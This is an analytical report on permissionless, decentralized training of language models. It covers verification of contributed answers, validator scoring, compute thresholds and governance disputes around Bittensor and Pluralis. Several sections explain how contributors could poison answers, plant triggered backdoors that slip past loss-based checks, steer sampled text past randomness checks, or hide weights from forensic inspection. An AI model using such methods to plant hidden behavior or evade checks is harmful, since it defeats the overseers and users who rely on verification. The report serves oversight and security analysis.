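When Ong and colleagues changed only the chips or the software, at most 28 exponents differed, which is below the limit of 38. When they added a hidden instruction to the prompt, at least 67 differed, and with a different model at least 125 did. The method also detected 16-bit arithmetic in place of 32-bit, and it made no errors in any of these tests. It has only a small margin for distinguishing 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic, and a slightly retrained model is also harder to catch because it may produce nearly the same activations as the original.

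TOPLOC proofs need little storage or computation. A proof takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 80 kilobytes for an answer of 10,000 tokens. In INTELLECT-2, making the proofs slowed the nodes by about 1%. Validators checked a random sample of the submissions, usually within a minute in the run with shorter answers, and expelled nodes that failed. A full cryptographic proof would need far more computation. Ong and colleagues calculate that one such system would take about 23 days to prove a single 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

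### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid TOPLOC proof shows that the right model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a model that is cheaper to run could write an answer and the right model could then supply the activations.

INTELLECT-2 therefore had further checks. Validators examined the probability that the right model assigned to each token, since text from another model tends to contain too many tokens with low probability under the right one. They also checked that nodes had not cut answers short to save computation. A formula assigned each node's problems based on its address and the step number, so nobody could pick the easy ones.

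The scores received less scrutiny. According to the launch post, the outside nodes graded their own answers. Jaghouar and colleagues describe only one check on these scores, which was that they had to fall within set limits.

Even perfect proof of where an answer came from would not show that a model should learn from it. The scoring program checks the final result, but the advantage applies to the whole answer. If a solution reaches the right number through a false step, or a working program contains something unsafe, training makes the bad part more likely along with the rest.

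### Poisoned answers

An attacker can exploit this deliberately. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested what happens when a malicious participant supplies a quarter of the answers in a shared run. Two of the three work at Gensyn, another company that develops decentralized training. They used models of 1.5 billion parameters and tried four kinds of tampering, all of which spread to the honest participants' models:

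- An irrelevant phrase appeared in nearly all of the honest models' answers within 40 rounds.
- A false piece of arithmetic took hold in about 90% of the cases measured.
- Code that relied on an untrusted outside library appeared in more than half of the programs.
- Answers became more than twice as long, which would make the model expensive to use.

Blagoev and colleagues designed the tampering to leave the scores intact, so a public graph of the rewards could look normal during it.

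When several participants answered each problem, the attack failed if the malicious share was very low. It worked with a much smaller share when one participant wrote all the answers to a problem. INTELLECT-2 probably used this riskier arrangement, because its nodes reported advantages, which a node can calculate only if it has the scores for the whole group.

Blagoev and colleagues also tested two defenses. In the first, participants reject any answer containing a token that their own copy of the model would be very unlikely to write. This stopped the irrelevant phrase and the unsafe code, but not the false arithmetic. It works only if everyone has the same model. In the second, a separate language model reads each answer and cancels the reward if it finds an error or something malicious. This also stopped the phrase and the code. The false arithmetic spread at first, but the honest participants'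 models unlearned it after about 50 rounds. Neither defense stopped the long answers, for which Blagoev and colleagues recommend a length limit suited to the task.

The version of the judge used in the experiments rejected about a quarter of the good, honest solutions. A larger version accepted 96% of them but missed more than a third of the irrelevant phrases. The attackers in these experiments did not try to get around the defenses, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

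Jaghouar and colleagues mention no poisoning of INTELLECT-2, but their checks mostly tested whether the right model had done the work, and might not have caught poisoning. A person or another model can at least read plain-text answers. Nobody can read a pseudo-gradient that way, so runs that accept pseudo-gradients from strangers, such as Covenant-72B, need a different kind of screening.

### Fixing the randomness in advance

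A stricter way to check answers is to control the randomness in them. A language model normally chooses each token partly at random, so a validator can judge only whether a choice was plausible. On Reliquary, the permissionless network that Fanucci and El Hassani built, a coordinator fixes the random numbers beforehand. For every possible token *v*, the node adds a fixed amount of noise, G(v), to the model's score, ℓ(v), and must choose the token with the highest total:

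chosen token = the *v* with the largest ℓ(v) + G(v)

With the right kind of noise, this gives each token the same chance as ordinary random sampling. But once the noise is fixed, the model's scores determine the choice, so the trainer can repeat the calculation and check whether it gets the same token. An honest node on typical settings matched about 98.6% of the time, counting only positions where the model was not almost certain of the next token. Nodes that had compressed the weights to 4 bits matched about 85.5% of the time. Reliquary rejects answers with a match rate below 90%. Where an accepted answer differs from the trainer's choice, the trainer learns from its own token, and the contributor receives no payment for that position.

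Reliquary used this method from October 22 to November 2, 2026, to train a 9-billion-parameter model on 15.75 billion tokens from 161 accounts. One server with eight chips did all the training. The match rate averaged 97.9%, and the trainer replaced 1.2% of the tokens. Unlike in INTELLECT-2, the coordinator graded the answers itself.

This check leaves much less room for text that the model did not write, but does not rule it out. A contributor can work out the noise for a whole answer in advance and could use it to steer the text while staying above the limit. Fanucci and El Hassani say they have no guarantee against contributors who adapt in this way. Another weakness is that the system regrades suspicious answers only after the model has trained on them. In 70 groups, regrading changed the score and the contributors lost their pay, but the model had already learned from their answers.

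### Did the models improve?

For INTELLECT-2, the answer is doubtful. Jaghouar and colleagues compared it with its base model on five tests:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

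The gains are very small. Each AIME competition has only 30 problems, so 2.2 points is less than one problem. The model also failed to learn to keep its reasoning to a length the user chooses, which was the run's second goal. Kryś and colleagues point to outside benchmarking in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B. They are unsure whether the cause was decentralized training or more general flaws in how developers use reinforcement learning. Jaghouar and colleagues explain the small gains more simply, saying that QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning and had little left to gain.

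Reliquary's results support that explanation, since its model had not yet had this kind of training and improved on all eight tests. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 17.3% to 43.6%. The largest gains came on the kinds of tasks used in training, and no comparison run was done without the new checking method. Still, the results are good evidence that training on answers from unvetted machines can make a model considerably more capable.

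Prime Intellect's next model, INTELLECT-3, used asynchronous reinforcement learning on a larger scale, but Epoch AI notes that the run was centralized. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) reports that the model beat GLM-4.5 Air, which the Chinese company Z.ai had trained from the same base model, on every test. This result supports the training method, but it is not evidence about work done on strangers' machines.

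Prime Intellect continued to use outside machines to generate text. Its *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) announced a project, with no waitlist, in which contributors ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-0528 to produce worked solutions. According to its *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025), contributors connected more than 1,250 chips within three days, and the project produced a public dataset of four million solutions.

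### Capability that a compute threshold can miss

Kryś and colleagues observe that several proposed rules set their thresholds by pretraining compute. Such rules would not count these runs at all, and even under a rule that counted all compute, the runs would add very little. Training Reliquary's model on 15.75 billion tokens took about 8.5 × 10^20 FLOP by the usual formula. Generating those tokens took roughly another 3 × 10^20, at two operations per weight for each token. Excluding discarded answers, the run therefore added about 10^21 FLOP to the model's total, or 0.01% of the EU's threshold of 10^25. The run more than doubled the model's score at fixing software bugs.

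The result also depends on which computing a rule counts. A rule that counted only the updates to the weights would leave out more than four-fifths of the computing in INTELLECT-2. SYNTHETIC-2 is even harder to classify, because its contributors produced a dataset of solutions and trained no model. Anyone can now train on those solutions without generating them again.

Lowering the threshold far enough to catch such runs would also cover a huge number of harmless projects. Repeated safety tests, like those suggested above for livestreamed runs, would be more precise, if they continued through reinforcement learning. Repeated testing is practical even on an open network. Reliquary tested its model about every 20 steps, though only for useful skills such as mathematics and programming.

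## Covenant-72B: training with strangers, and who was in charge

INTELLECT-2 and Reliquary let strangers write practice answers but kept the training itself on trusted machines, while Covenant AI let strangers do the training. Anyone with powerful enough hardware could help train its 72.7-billion-parameter model, Covenant-72B, without asking permission. According to Covenant AI's progress report *Checkpoint-One*, the run began on September 12, 2025. The company announced the finished model in March 2026, after about 1.1 trillion tokens of training.

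The run took place on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own cryptocurrency, TAO, for work on AI projects. It consists of subnets, each with its own task, owner and token. Covenant AI operated Subnet 3, where contributors earned tokens for improving the model. An earlier run there had produced a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, called that run the first truly permissionless pretraining run they knew of.

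Covenant-72B's training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual formula, eight times the figure for INTELLECT-1 and about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Lidin and colleagues compared the model with two others of similar size that were trained in ordinary data centers. The table adds compute estimates from the same formula to their comparison.

| Model | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge (school science) |
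|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 | 80.6 | 56.8 |
| K2, 65B | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5 | 82.9 | 53.8 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 | 84.3 | 57.4 |

Covenant-72B narrowly beat LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU with a little over half the compute, but did worse on the other two tests. K2, from the open research project LLM360, is the fairer comparison because it used about as much compute as Covenant-72B, and neither of these two models is clearly better. A short final training phase on 14.2 billion tokens of selected text raised Covenant-72B's MMLU score from 62.5. Nous left this kind of phase out of Consilience.

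Matching LLaMA-2-70B was unremarkable by 2026, because Meta had released that model in 2023. In *ImportAI 449* (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024, but that it might seem a bit old-fashioned now. The run is more interesting for how Covenant AI organized the work.

### Who took part, and with what

Covenant AI's training method, SparseLoCo, combines DiLoCo's long stretches of separate training with the 146-fold compression described earlier. In each round, every node takes 30 training steps in a fixed 20-minute window and uploads its compressed pseudo-gradient to Cloudflare's online storage. The validator selects which contributions to use, and every node downloads and averages them.

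Lidin and colleagues report that this exchange took 70 seconds per round, on connections limited to 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. Those figures are inconsistent. At the stated compression, each contribution is about 2 gigabytes, which would take more than two minutes to upload at 110 megabits per second. Downloading 19 others at 500 would take about ten minutes. The 70 seconds would make sense if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which is eight times as fast.

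If so, few homes could have kept up. The hardware also makes it unlikely that contributors used home internet connections, although BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), an article by a blockchain services company, describes them as anonymous miners who did. Covenant AI expected each node to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, data-center chips a generation newer than INTELLECT-1's H100s. Nobody vetted the contributors, but they had to own or rent a very expensive server.

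Published accounts also give different numbers of participants. On the model's download page, Lidin and colleagues list "20+", while the crypto news outlet Unchained's *Covenant AI Calls Bittensor Decentralization Theatre, Exits Network as TAO Falls 15%* gives more than 70. The appendix to the Covenant-72B paper reconciles the two, since "20+" is roughly the number taking part at any one time and 70 is the total. On average, 24.4 nodes submitted work in each round, and the validator accepted 16.9, with a maximum of 20. Nodes came and went, and at least 70 different IDs contributed over the whole run.

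Lidin and colleagues call 70 a lower bound on the number of participants, because an ID on Bittensor can pass from one owner to another. But one owner can also hold several IDs, as on Psyche, so the number of independent owners could be higher or lower than 70.

Even the amount of training is an estimate. Covenant AI explains that contributors send only pseudo-gradients and can speed up their own software, so nobody can count exactly how much text they process. With the standard settings, a node processes about 11.8 million tokens per round, which over 16.9 nodes and 6,190 rounds gives 1.23 trillion tokens, about 12% more than the published figure. Neither number includes the submissions that the validator rejected, which were nearly a third of the total. An error of this size hardly matters for a run at a twentieth of the EU's threshold, but it could matter for a run near the threshold.

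### How the validator scores contributions

Covenant AI's system, Gauntlet, measures whether a contribution improves the model. It doesn't try to establish exactly how the contributor produced it, whereas INTELLECT-2's validators checked whether the right model had produced an answer. The details below come mainly from the 2025 paper by Lidin and colleagues, and some settings may have changed for the larger run.

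1. **Basic checks.** The validator confirms that a contribution arrived on time and in the right format. It also compares a few of the node's weights with its own to estimate how many steps the node has fallen behind. More than three counts as a failure, and each failure cuts the node's running score (step 3) by a quarter.
2. **Loss before and after.** The validator picks some of the nodes at random. For each one, it measures the model's loss on a small batch of random text, applies that node's contribution alone, and measures again: improvement = loss(θ) − loss(θ − βΔ). Here θ stands for the current weights, Δ for the node's pseudo-gradient and β for a small step size.
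3. **Assigned against random text.** Each node has its own portion of text to train on in each round. If it really used that text, its contribution should help more there than on random text. The validator records +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and keeps a running average.
4. **Ranking.** The size of the improvement varies a lot from round to round, even for a node that always works in the same way. The validator therefore looks only at the order in which the nodes finish. It feeds this into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, which gradually raises the nodes that keep beating others.
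5. **Selection.** The validator multiplies each node's rating by its running average from step 3. The nodes with the highest scores contribute to the model.
6. **Scaling.** The system scales the selected contributions by their median size, so that nobody can dominate the average by sending enormous numbers.

A small example with invented numbers shows how these steps work together. Suppose that four nodes submit work, and the validator measures these improvements:

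| Node | What it did | Improvement on random text | Improvement on its assigned text | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trained honestly | 0.0040 | 0.0052 | +1 |
| B | Copied A's work | 0.0040 | 0.0039 | −1 |
| C | Sent random numbers | −0.0010 | −0.0011 | −1 |
| D | Tried to wreck the model | −0.3000 | −0.2990 | +1 |

C and D make the model worse, so their ratings fall. B ties with A in the ranking because it sent the same contribution, but A's work has no special connection to B's text, so over many rounds B's marks will be positive about as often as negative and its running average will stay near zero. If each new mark has a weight of 10%, ten positive marks in a row raise A's average from zero to 0.65. If both have a rating of 25, A's score is about 16 and B's is about 0.

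Suppose the validator selects three nodes whose contributions have sizes of 0.9, 1.0 and 40. In a plain average, the largest could supply about 95% of the update. The system shrinks it to about the median size, 1.0, so it supplies roughly a third.

The rewards also discourage people from splitting their hardware among many accounts. In the 2025 version, a node's payment depended on the square of the difference between its score and the lowest score. One node 2 points above the lowest would earn 4 shares, while two nodes each 1 point above it would earn only 2 shares between them.

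There is reasonably good evidence that Gauntlet handles ordinary problems. In simulations, ratings rose for a node that processed twice the usual amount of text and fell for one that was three rounds behind. The 1.2-billion-parameter model did about as well on standard tests as a conventionally trained one, although it may have seen more text. In the Covenant-72B run, the validator didn't fill all the available places on average, even though more than 20 nodes were submitting work, which suggests that it was rejecting contributions. The finished model is also good, so no saboteur can have done severe lasting damage.

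Lidin and colleagues acknowledge two gaps. First, a node can send a harmful contribution before its score has time to fall. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator could compare only 5 nodes per round, while 15 contributed to the model, so most contributions were included based on the node's record. Scaling limits the damage from a single bad contribution. The second gap is malicious behavior that the scoring doesn't detect.

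### Useful work with a backdoor in it

A backdoor is a hidden behavior, planted during training, that appears only in response to a certain trigger. It may have almost no effect on Gauntlet's measurements, because the validator's random sample of ordinary text is very unlikely to contain the trigger. Suppose a fifth node, E, trains on its assigned text but also inserts a backdoor. Its row in the table could look much like A's, and E would get paid.

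Research on centralized training suggests that very little poisoned data is needed to put a backdoor in a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included a few poisoned documents. These documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

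Souly and colleagues' results suggest that large models are not harder to poison. People had often assumed they were, because they thought an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data. The study's 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, less than 4% of what one node in the Covenant-72B run processed in a single round.

This doesn't prove the same attack would have worked on Covenant-72B. Souly and colleagues' largest model was less than a fifth of its size, and they chose gibberish partly because it is easy to measure during pretraining. In a shared run, averaging and compression might weaken or remove a backdoor. But a malicious node controls everything about its contribution, while the attacker in those experiments controlled only a few documents.

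Poisoning is a risk for any developer who trains on text from the web. In a permissionless run, a contributor can also secretly train on text nobody else has, so the organizers could miss the poison even if they searched their own dataset thoroughly.

When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on clean text, the backdoor weakened slowly, and how much it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which clean data had the opposite effect. In a harmless test, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a model under instructions to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. After training on the same lists mixed with 100,000 clean ones, it answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt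 mentioned a certain name, and never without that name.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples provide a contrast, without which training can't link the hidden behavior to the trigger rather than to the task as a whole. Their language-model experiments covered only fine-tuning of small models, so the effect may not carry over to pretraining. If it does, testing each contribution separately, as Gauntlet does, could be misleading, because a contribution might be harmless alone but harmful when combined with honest contributions from others.

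*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the closest experiment to a shared run. Several organizations each fine-tune a model on private data and swap the results with their neighbors. One malicious node planted a backdoor in the models of neighbors that had never seen a poisoned example, and the trigger worked 48–63% of the time on average. With a defense called CHORUS, each node tests how an incoming update behaves and compares it with its own version before accepting it. This reduced the average success rate to at most 2.2%.

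That is encouraging, but CHORUS relies on each node having its own trusted version of the model. Covenant-72B's nodes all returned to the same shared weights every round, so a backdoor that got in once would be in every node's copy. A validator could perhaps keep an older checkpoint for comparison, though it would have to distinguish a hidden behavior from what the model had legitimately learned since.

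None of these studies tested an attack on a permissionless pretraining run, so they don't show how easily a stranger could get a backdoor past Gauntlet. It is also unclear whether Covenant-72B contains a backdoor, because Lidin and colleagues describe no search for one and good scores on ordinary tests would not rule one out.

### What Covenant AI decided

Strangers could supply the computing power, but Covenant AI made most of the decisions that shaped the model. It chose the training text, a public collection of web pages called DCLM, and prepared it in advance for the nodes to download. For the final phase, it chose a mix of about a quarter instructions, a quarter ordinary web text, and the rest synthetic web text, code and mathematics.

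Covenant AI also wrote the standard training software. Contributors could modify it to run faster, and the company then shortened the time window for each round. During the run, when fewer nodes than expected took part, the company held the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) steady for 13,500 steps to allow for a longer run. When progress later stalled, it multiplied each round's combined update by 0.65 instead of 1.

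It is less clear who controlled the validator. Bittensor allows several validators, which must each put tokens at risk as a stake. According to Lidin and colleagues' 2025 paper, the validator with the largest stake supplied the official checkpoints and the list of selected nodes. Covenant AI's progress report doesn't name the operator, but it describes how the validator ran out of memory and how the team fixed the problem. The company evidently controlled the software and probably also ran the machine.

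The company also released the model, publishing checkpoints during the run and the finished weights afterward, under a license that lets anyone use and modify them. It then turned the model into a chatbot by fine-tuning it outside the network on another 14.8 billion tokens. A contributor who objected to the data or the release would have had no obvious remedy except to leave.

"Permissionless" therefore describes who could supply machines more than who ran the project. An overseer would have had a company to contact, Covenant AI, whatever its legal responsibility. Covenant AI could probably have stopped the run by switching off the validator, but the code and checkpoints were public, so someone else could have continued the work. The company also depended on Cloudflare, which stored every contribution, and Bittensor, which provided the payments.

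### The break with Bittensor

The relationship with Bittensor fell apart a month after the announcement. Until then the two sides had worked closely together. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, and Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, are both authors of the 2025 Gauntlet paper. They also appeared together to discuss the new model, as reported in TAO Daily's *Const and Sam Dare Discusses Covenant-72B Launch at Covenant AI's TGIF*. (Steeves goes by "Const" online.)

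On April 9, 2026, Dare announced that Covenant AI was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) gives Dare's account. Dare called Bittensor's central promise, that nobody controls the network, "a lie." Formally, three people known as the triumvirate jointly manage upgrades to the blockchain, but Dare said that Steeves controlled all three and made changes whenever he liked. Dare also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant AI in four ways. Steeves answered the next day, as The Block reported in *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

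| Dare's allegation | Steeves's answer |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended emissions, the new tokens that the network pays out, to Covenant AI's subnets. | He has no power to do that. He sold some of his tokens in the subnets because they were not running, and this affected emissions as any sale would. |
| He took away the team's power to moderate its own chat channels. | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism and later restored the ability. |
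| He shut down subnet infrastructure on his own authority. | He did not know what this referred to. |
| He put pressure on the team with large, visible token sales during disputes. | The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. |

The two men's accounts of the payments may describe the same event. Bittensor divides new tokens among its subnets according to how much TAO people have invested in each, so a large investor can reduce a subnet's income by selling, without any special power to suspend it. The blockchain's public record of transactions should help to show whether Steeves's sales were big enough to matter. In April, BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* noted that nobody had independently confirmed Covenant AI's allegations.

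Steeves did not respond to the broader charge that he controlled the triumvirate. On the day of Dare's announcement, a new website called Tao Papers published what it described as leaked documents. According to Unchained, the site's main allegation is that 38 of 41 network upgrades between 2023 and 2026 came from systems under Steeves's control, and that the other two signers approved them within minutes. If true, this would support Dare's account, but the site and its timing call for some caution.

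Bittensor's formal structure is better documented. According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, only the triumvirate can upgrade the blockchain, and one organization, the Rao Foundation, operates the computers that approve its transactions. In June 2026, Steeves published a plan to decentralize the network fully by around December 2027. The plan makes it hard to argue that nobody controlled Bittensor in April, but it doesn't show that Steeves misused his position.

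Both men had a lot of money at stake. TAO's price fell 15% within two hours of the announcement. BlockEden.xyz reports that Dare sold about 37,000 TAO, worth roughly $10 million, as he left.

The dispute showed that a "decentralized" run can have two layers of control. Covenant AI decided how to train the model, while others controlled the system that paid contributors. Anyone who can cut the payments can probably drive away many contributors without changing the weights or the training code. That gives an overseer another way to influence a run, although it would work less well on contributors who don't depend on the money.

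### The subnet after Covenant AI

Covenant AI's departure did not end training on Subnet 3. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* (2026) reports that Steeves relaunched the subnet as Teutonic within four days, using a different method. He said he had written the original mechanism himself and now considered it too limited. Dare still held the subnet's owner key, and Steeves advised people not to buy its token until the ownership was settled. Bittensor later introduced a system called Conviction, which links control of a subnet to tokens that people agree to lock up, so that an owner can't sell everything and leave overnight. Around the end of May, Victor reported in *Bittensor This Week* that Conviction had gone live.

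Teutonic works as a contest. Anyone can download the current best model, the "king," and try to improve it with any data, software and hardware they like. A program then tests the king and the modified model, the "challenger," on the same text. If the challenger's loss is lower by more than 0.0015, with enough statistical confidence, the challenger becomes the new king.

The first full contest ran from June 2 to August 10, 2026. *Teutonic-I 10B*, Dendrite Holdings' page for the resulting model, reports 2,163 duels and 203 changes of king. Despite its name, the model has 8.6 billion parameters. It reportedly scored 75.3 on MMLU, compared with 67.1 for Covenant-72B, a model more than eight times as large. Dendrite Holdings cautions that nobody has independently reproduced the results, and it doesn't say whether anyone checked the training data for test questions. As with Marin, some could have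 been included by accident, and the risk is greater when every contestant chooses data privately.

Teutonic gives contributors much more freedom than Covenant AI did, and outsiders know less about the training. The organizers set the model's design and the test, but have not named the test's 12 datasets. Contestants don't have to disclose how much text they train on, so outsiders can't use the usual formula to estimate training compute. Anyone making an estimate would also have to decide whether to include the challengers that lost.

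The contest is probably more exposed to backdoors as well. In the Covenant-72B run, a malicious contribution would have been one of about 17 averaged together. In Teutonic, the winner's full weights become the shared model, so nothing dilutes a backdoor, and the test measures only loss. Later contestants then build on those weights. Dendrite Holdings warns that the model has no documented safety training and advises users to review its required custom code before running it.

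Steeves's stated goal is a model with a trillion parameters, and BlockEden.xyz reported plans to begin that run in May 2026. The next step is a smaller model. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, a copy of the project's model page, describes a starting point with about 110 billion parameters, of which about 7.3 billion are active for any one token. Its weights were still random. Another group, Macrocosmos, has already worked at that scale, but without opening the run to strangers. Its *Orion-100B* lists permissionless participation as a future step.

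## Pluralis-8B: a model split among its contributors, and who can stop it

In INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B, every training node held a full copy of the model, so a contributor who fell out with the organizers could leave with a working copy. Pluralis Research, a startup backed by venture capital, gives each contributor only a few layers. According to Fortune (2025), its founder, Alexander Long, wants to train models too large to fit on a single small machine. Splitting the model also has a commercial purpose, because Pluralis wants contributors to own shares in the models they train, and those shares would be worth little if anyone could take a full copy.

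### The run of May and June 2026

Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion parameters. Its training lasted 40 days, from May 14 to June 23, 2026, and used 500 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. (Pluralis's *What is Agora?* gives 531.8 billion tokens.) Avraham and colleagues measured 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute, about half as much as INTELLECT-1 used and less than a three-hundredth of the EU's threshold. The usual formula gives only 2.6 × 10^22, perhaps because it doesn't count the calculations that Agora, Pluralis's training system, repeats to save memory.

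Pluralis ran the first 5,000 steps on its own machines and then let the public in. A contributor needed a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of system memory, a 200-megabit connection and a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. Over the whole run, 330 contributor nodes took part, with 669 joins and 607 departures, counting machines that left and came back. Pluralis admitted only about 60 contributors at a time, and demand was much higher. It received requests from 612 internet addresses and admitted 208 of them, typically after several hours.

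More than half of the contributors' nodes used gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and 5090, but many contributors probably rented their machines from cloud companies rather than running them at home. The median node had 504 gigabytes of system memory, far more than a gaming computer has, and Pluralis' *Agora Client*, the company's guide to joining a run, includes options for renting cloud machines.

The dashboard showed Pluralis supplying 92% of the computing power in the first days after the opening. That share later fell as Pluralis withdrew some machines and contributors filled the places. Once the run had settled, Pluralis had 44 machines. If all the machines in the run were equally fast, Pluralis supplied about 56% of the computing power and contributors supplied the rest.

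For each unit of theoretical chip capacity, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s does when training a Llama model of about the same size. Its training error stayed slightly above that of a centralized comparison run, which Pluralis stopped after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. Both runs used the same compression, so the small gap shows that unreliable machines did little harm, but it does not measure the effect of compression. In a separate test with a 1-billion-parameter model, Avraham and colleagues found that compression did no visible harm.

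### Seven stages

Agora divides the model's 32 layers into seven stages. The first stage has six layers and the table that turns tokens into numbers. Each of the five middle stages has four layers. The last stage has six layers and the part that calculates the prediction error. Machines called workers each hold a copy of one stage. Other programs, called trainers, hold no weights but direct the traffic:

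1. A trainer sends a passage of 4,096 tokens to a worker in the first stage. The worker runs the passage through its layers and returns the result.
2. The trainer forwards that result to a worker in the second stage, and so on up to the last stage, which calculates the error. Within each stage, the trainer favors fast workers and skips any that don't respond.
3. The corrections go back through the same workers in reverse order. Each worker calculates the gradient for its own layers and keeps it.
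4. Once the workers in a stage have processed 2,048 passages between them, each one adjusts its own weights.
5. Every 20 steps, the workers in a stage average 5% of their weights. They choose a different 5% each time, so every weight gets its turn within 400 steps.

Without compression, each handover would contain 5,120 numbers per token. Pluralis designed the layers to add to the signal only along about 51 shared directions, so a worker needs to send only about 51 numbers per token.

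Contributors could join only the middle stages, so each of their machines held 4 of the 32 layers. Someone who kept rejoining until they had served in all five middle stages could have collected 20 layers, but not the first six or the last six. This protection depended on Pluralis alone holding both ends of the model. Avraham and colleagues note that the newer design makes the first stage light enough to open to contributors.

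### Making stolen pieces incompatible

In a network where outsiders can hold any stage, an attacker could rejoin under new names until they had held every stage, saving its weights each time. Weights change slowly late in training, so stages saved on different days would probably still work together fairly well. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2025) proposes a way to prevent this.

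Suppose one stage ends by multiplying its numbers by a matrix V, and the next begins by multiplying the result by a matrix U. V and U affect the model's answers only through their product, V × U. The first machine picks a random transform T, here the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), whose inverse T⁻¹ has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). The first machine replaces V with V × T, and the second replaces U with T⁻¹ × U. The product stays the same because T and T⁻¹ cancel. Both machines then delete the transform.

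| | V (rows) | U (rows) | V × U (rows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transform | (1, 2), (3, 4) | (2, 0), (1, 1) | (4, 2), (10, 4) |
| After the transform | (−2, 1), (−4, 3) | (−1, −1), (2, 0) | (4, 2), (10, 4) |
| Old V with new U | (1, 2), (3, 4) | (−1, −1), (2, 0) | (3, −1), (5, −3) |

The model gives the same answers before and after the transform, but a piece from before it no longer works with a piece from after it. The network applies a new transform on top of the earlier ones at every boundary between stages, for example every 30 seconds. To combine a piece from Monday with one from Tuesday, an attacker would need every transform applied in between, which the machines have deleted. The two machines at a boundary have the newest transform, so the network makes anyone who rejoins wait two rounds before assigning them a stage.

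Long and colleagues tested the idea on small models. They applied 10,000 transforms in a row to finished versions of Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). With 32-bit numbers, perplexity changed by less than 0.01. With 16-bit numbers, accumulated rounding errors eventually made the models unusable, unless the machine kept a more precise copy on disk. For the 1-billion-parameter model, a transform every 30 seconds added about 3% to response time, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to graphics memory use. During training, a transform every 100 steps added 1.6% to training time and less than 1% to memory use. Three sizes of GPT-2, an older OpenAI design, ended with almost the same error with and without the transforms.

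In another experiment, a model assembled from mismatched pieces started out no better than an untrained one, and repairing it with further training took at least 60% of the computing needed to train a model from scratch. Stealing every piece would therefore save an attacker at most 40% of that computing.

All of these experiments ran on a single machine. Pluralis-8B seems not to have used the transforms. Avraham and colleagues don't list them among the run's components, and they measured how little the weights changed between snapshots, a measurement that would make no sense if random transforms had been scrambling the weights.

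The method also assumes that no attacker is in every stage at once. How safe this assumption is depends heavily on the number of stages. Suppose an attacker runs seven machines under seven names, and the network assigns each to one of seven stages at random. The chance that they cover all seven is 7!/7^7, or about 0.6%, so the attacker would need about 160 attempts on average. With 30 machines and 30 stages, the chance per attempt is about one in 780 billion. The transforms don't protect against an organizer with its own machines in every stage, which Pluralis had. They also can't stop someone from training another model on the model's answers, much as SYNTHETIC-2 collected solutions from DeepSeek-R1 for others to train on.

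### No file to leak, and none to inspect

If the method works at scale, no complete set of weights would exist for anyone to steal or publish by mistake. Anyone with the weights of an openly released model can train away its safeguards and share the result, and the method would remove this serious risk. It would also avoid the early release of untested checkpoints that comes with a livestreamed run.

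Safety researchers also lack a complete set of weights. They could still send the model questions through the network and judge the answers, but some of the most informative tests require the weights. Testers often fine-tune a model to find out how dangerous it could become, and they may need to study its internal calculations to look for a hidden backdoor. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method rules out inspecting or disabling the weights, and that it could help people run harmful AI services "without fear of takedown or forensic analysis." They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behavior together and publish measurements continuously. This would help with problems that show up in ordinary use, but would probably miss a backdoor whose trigger nobody has tried.

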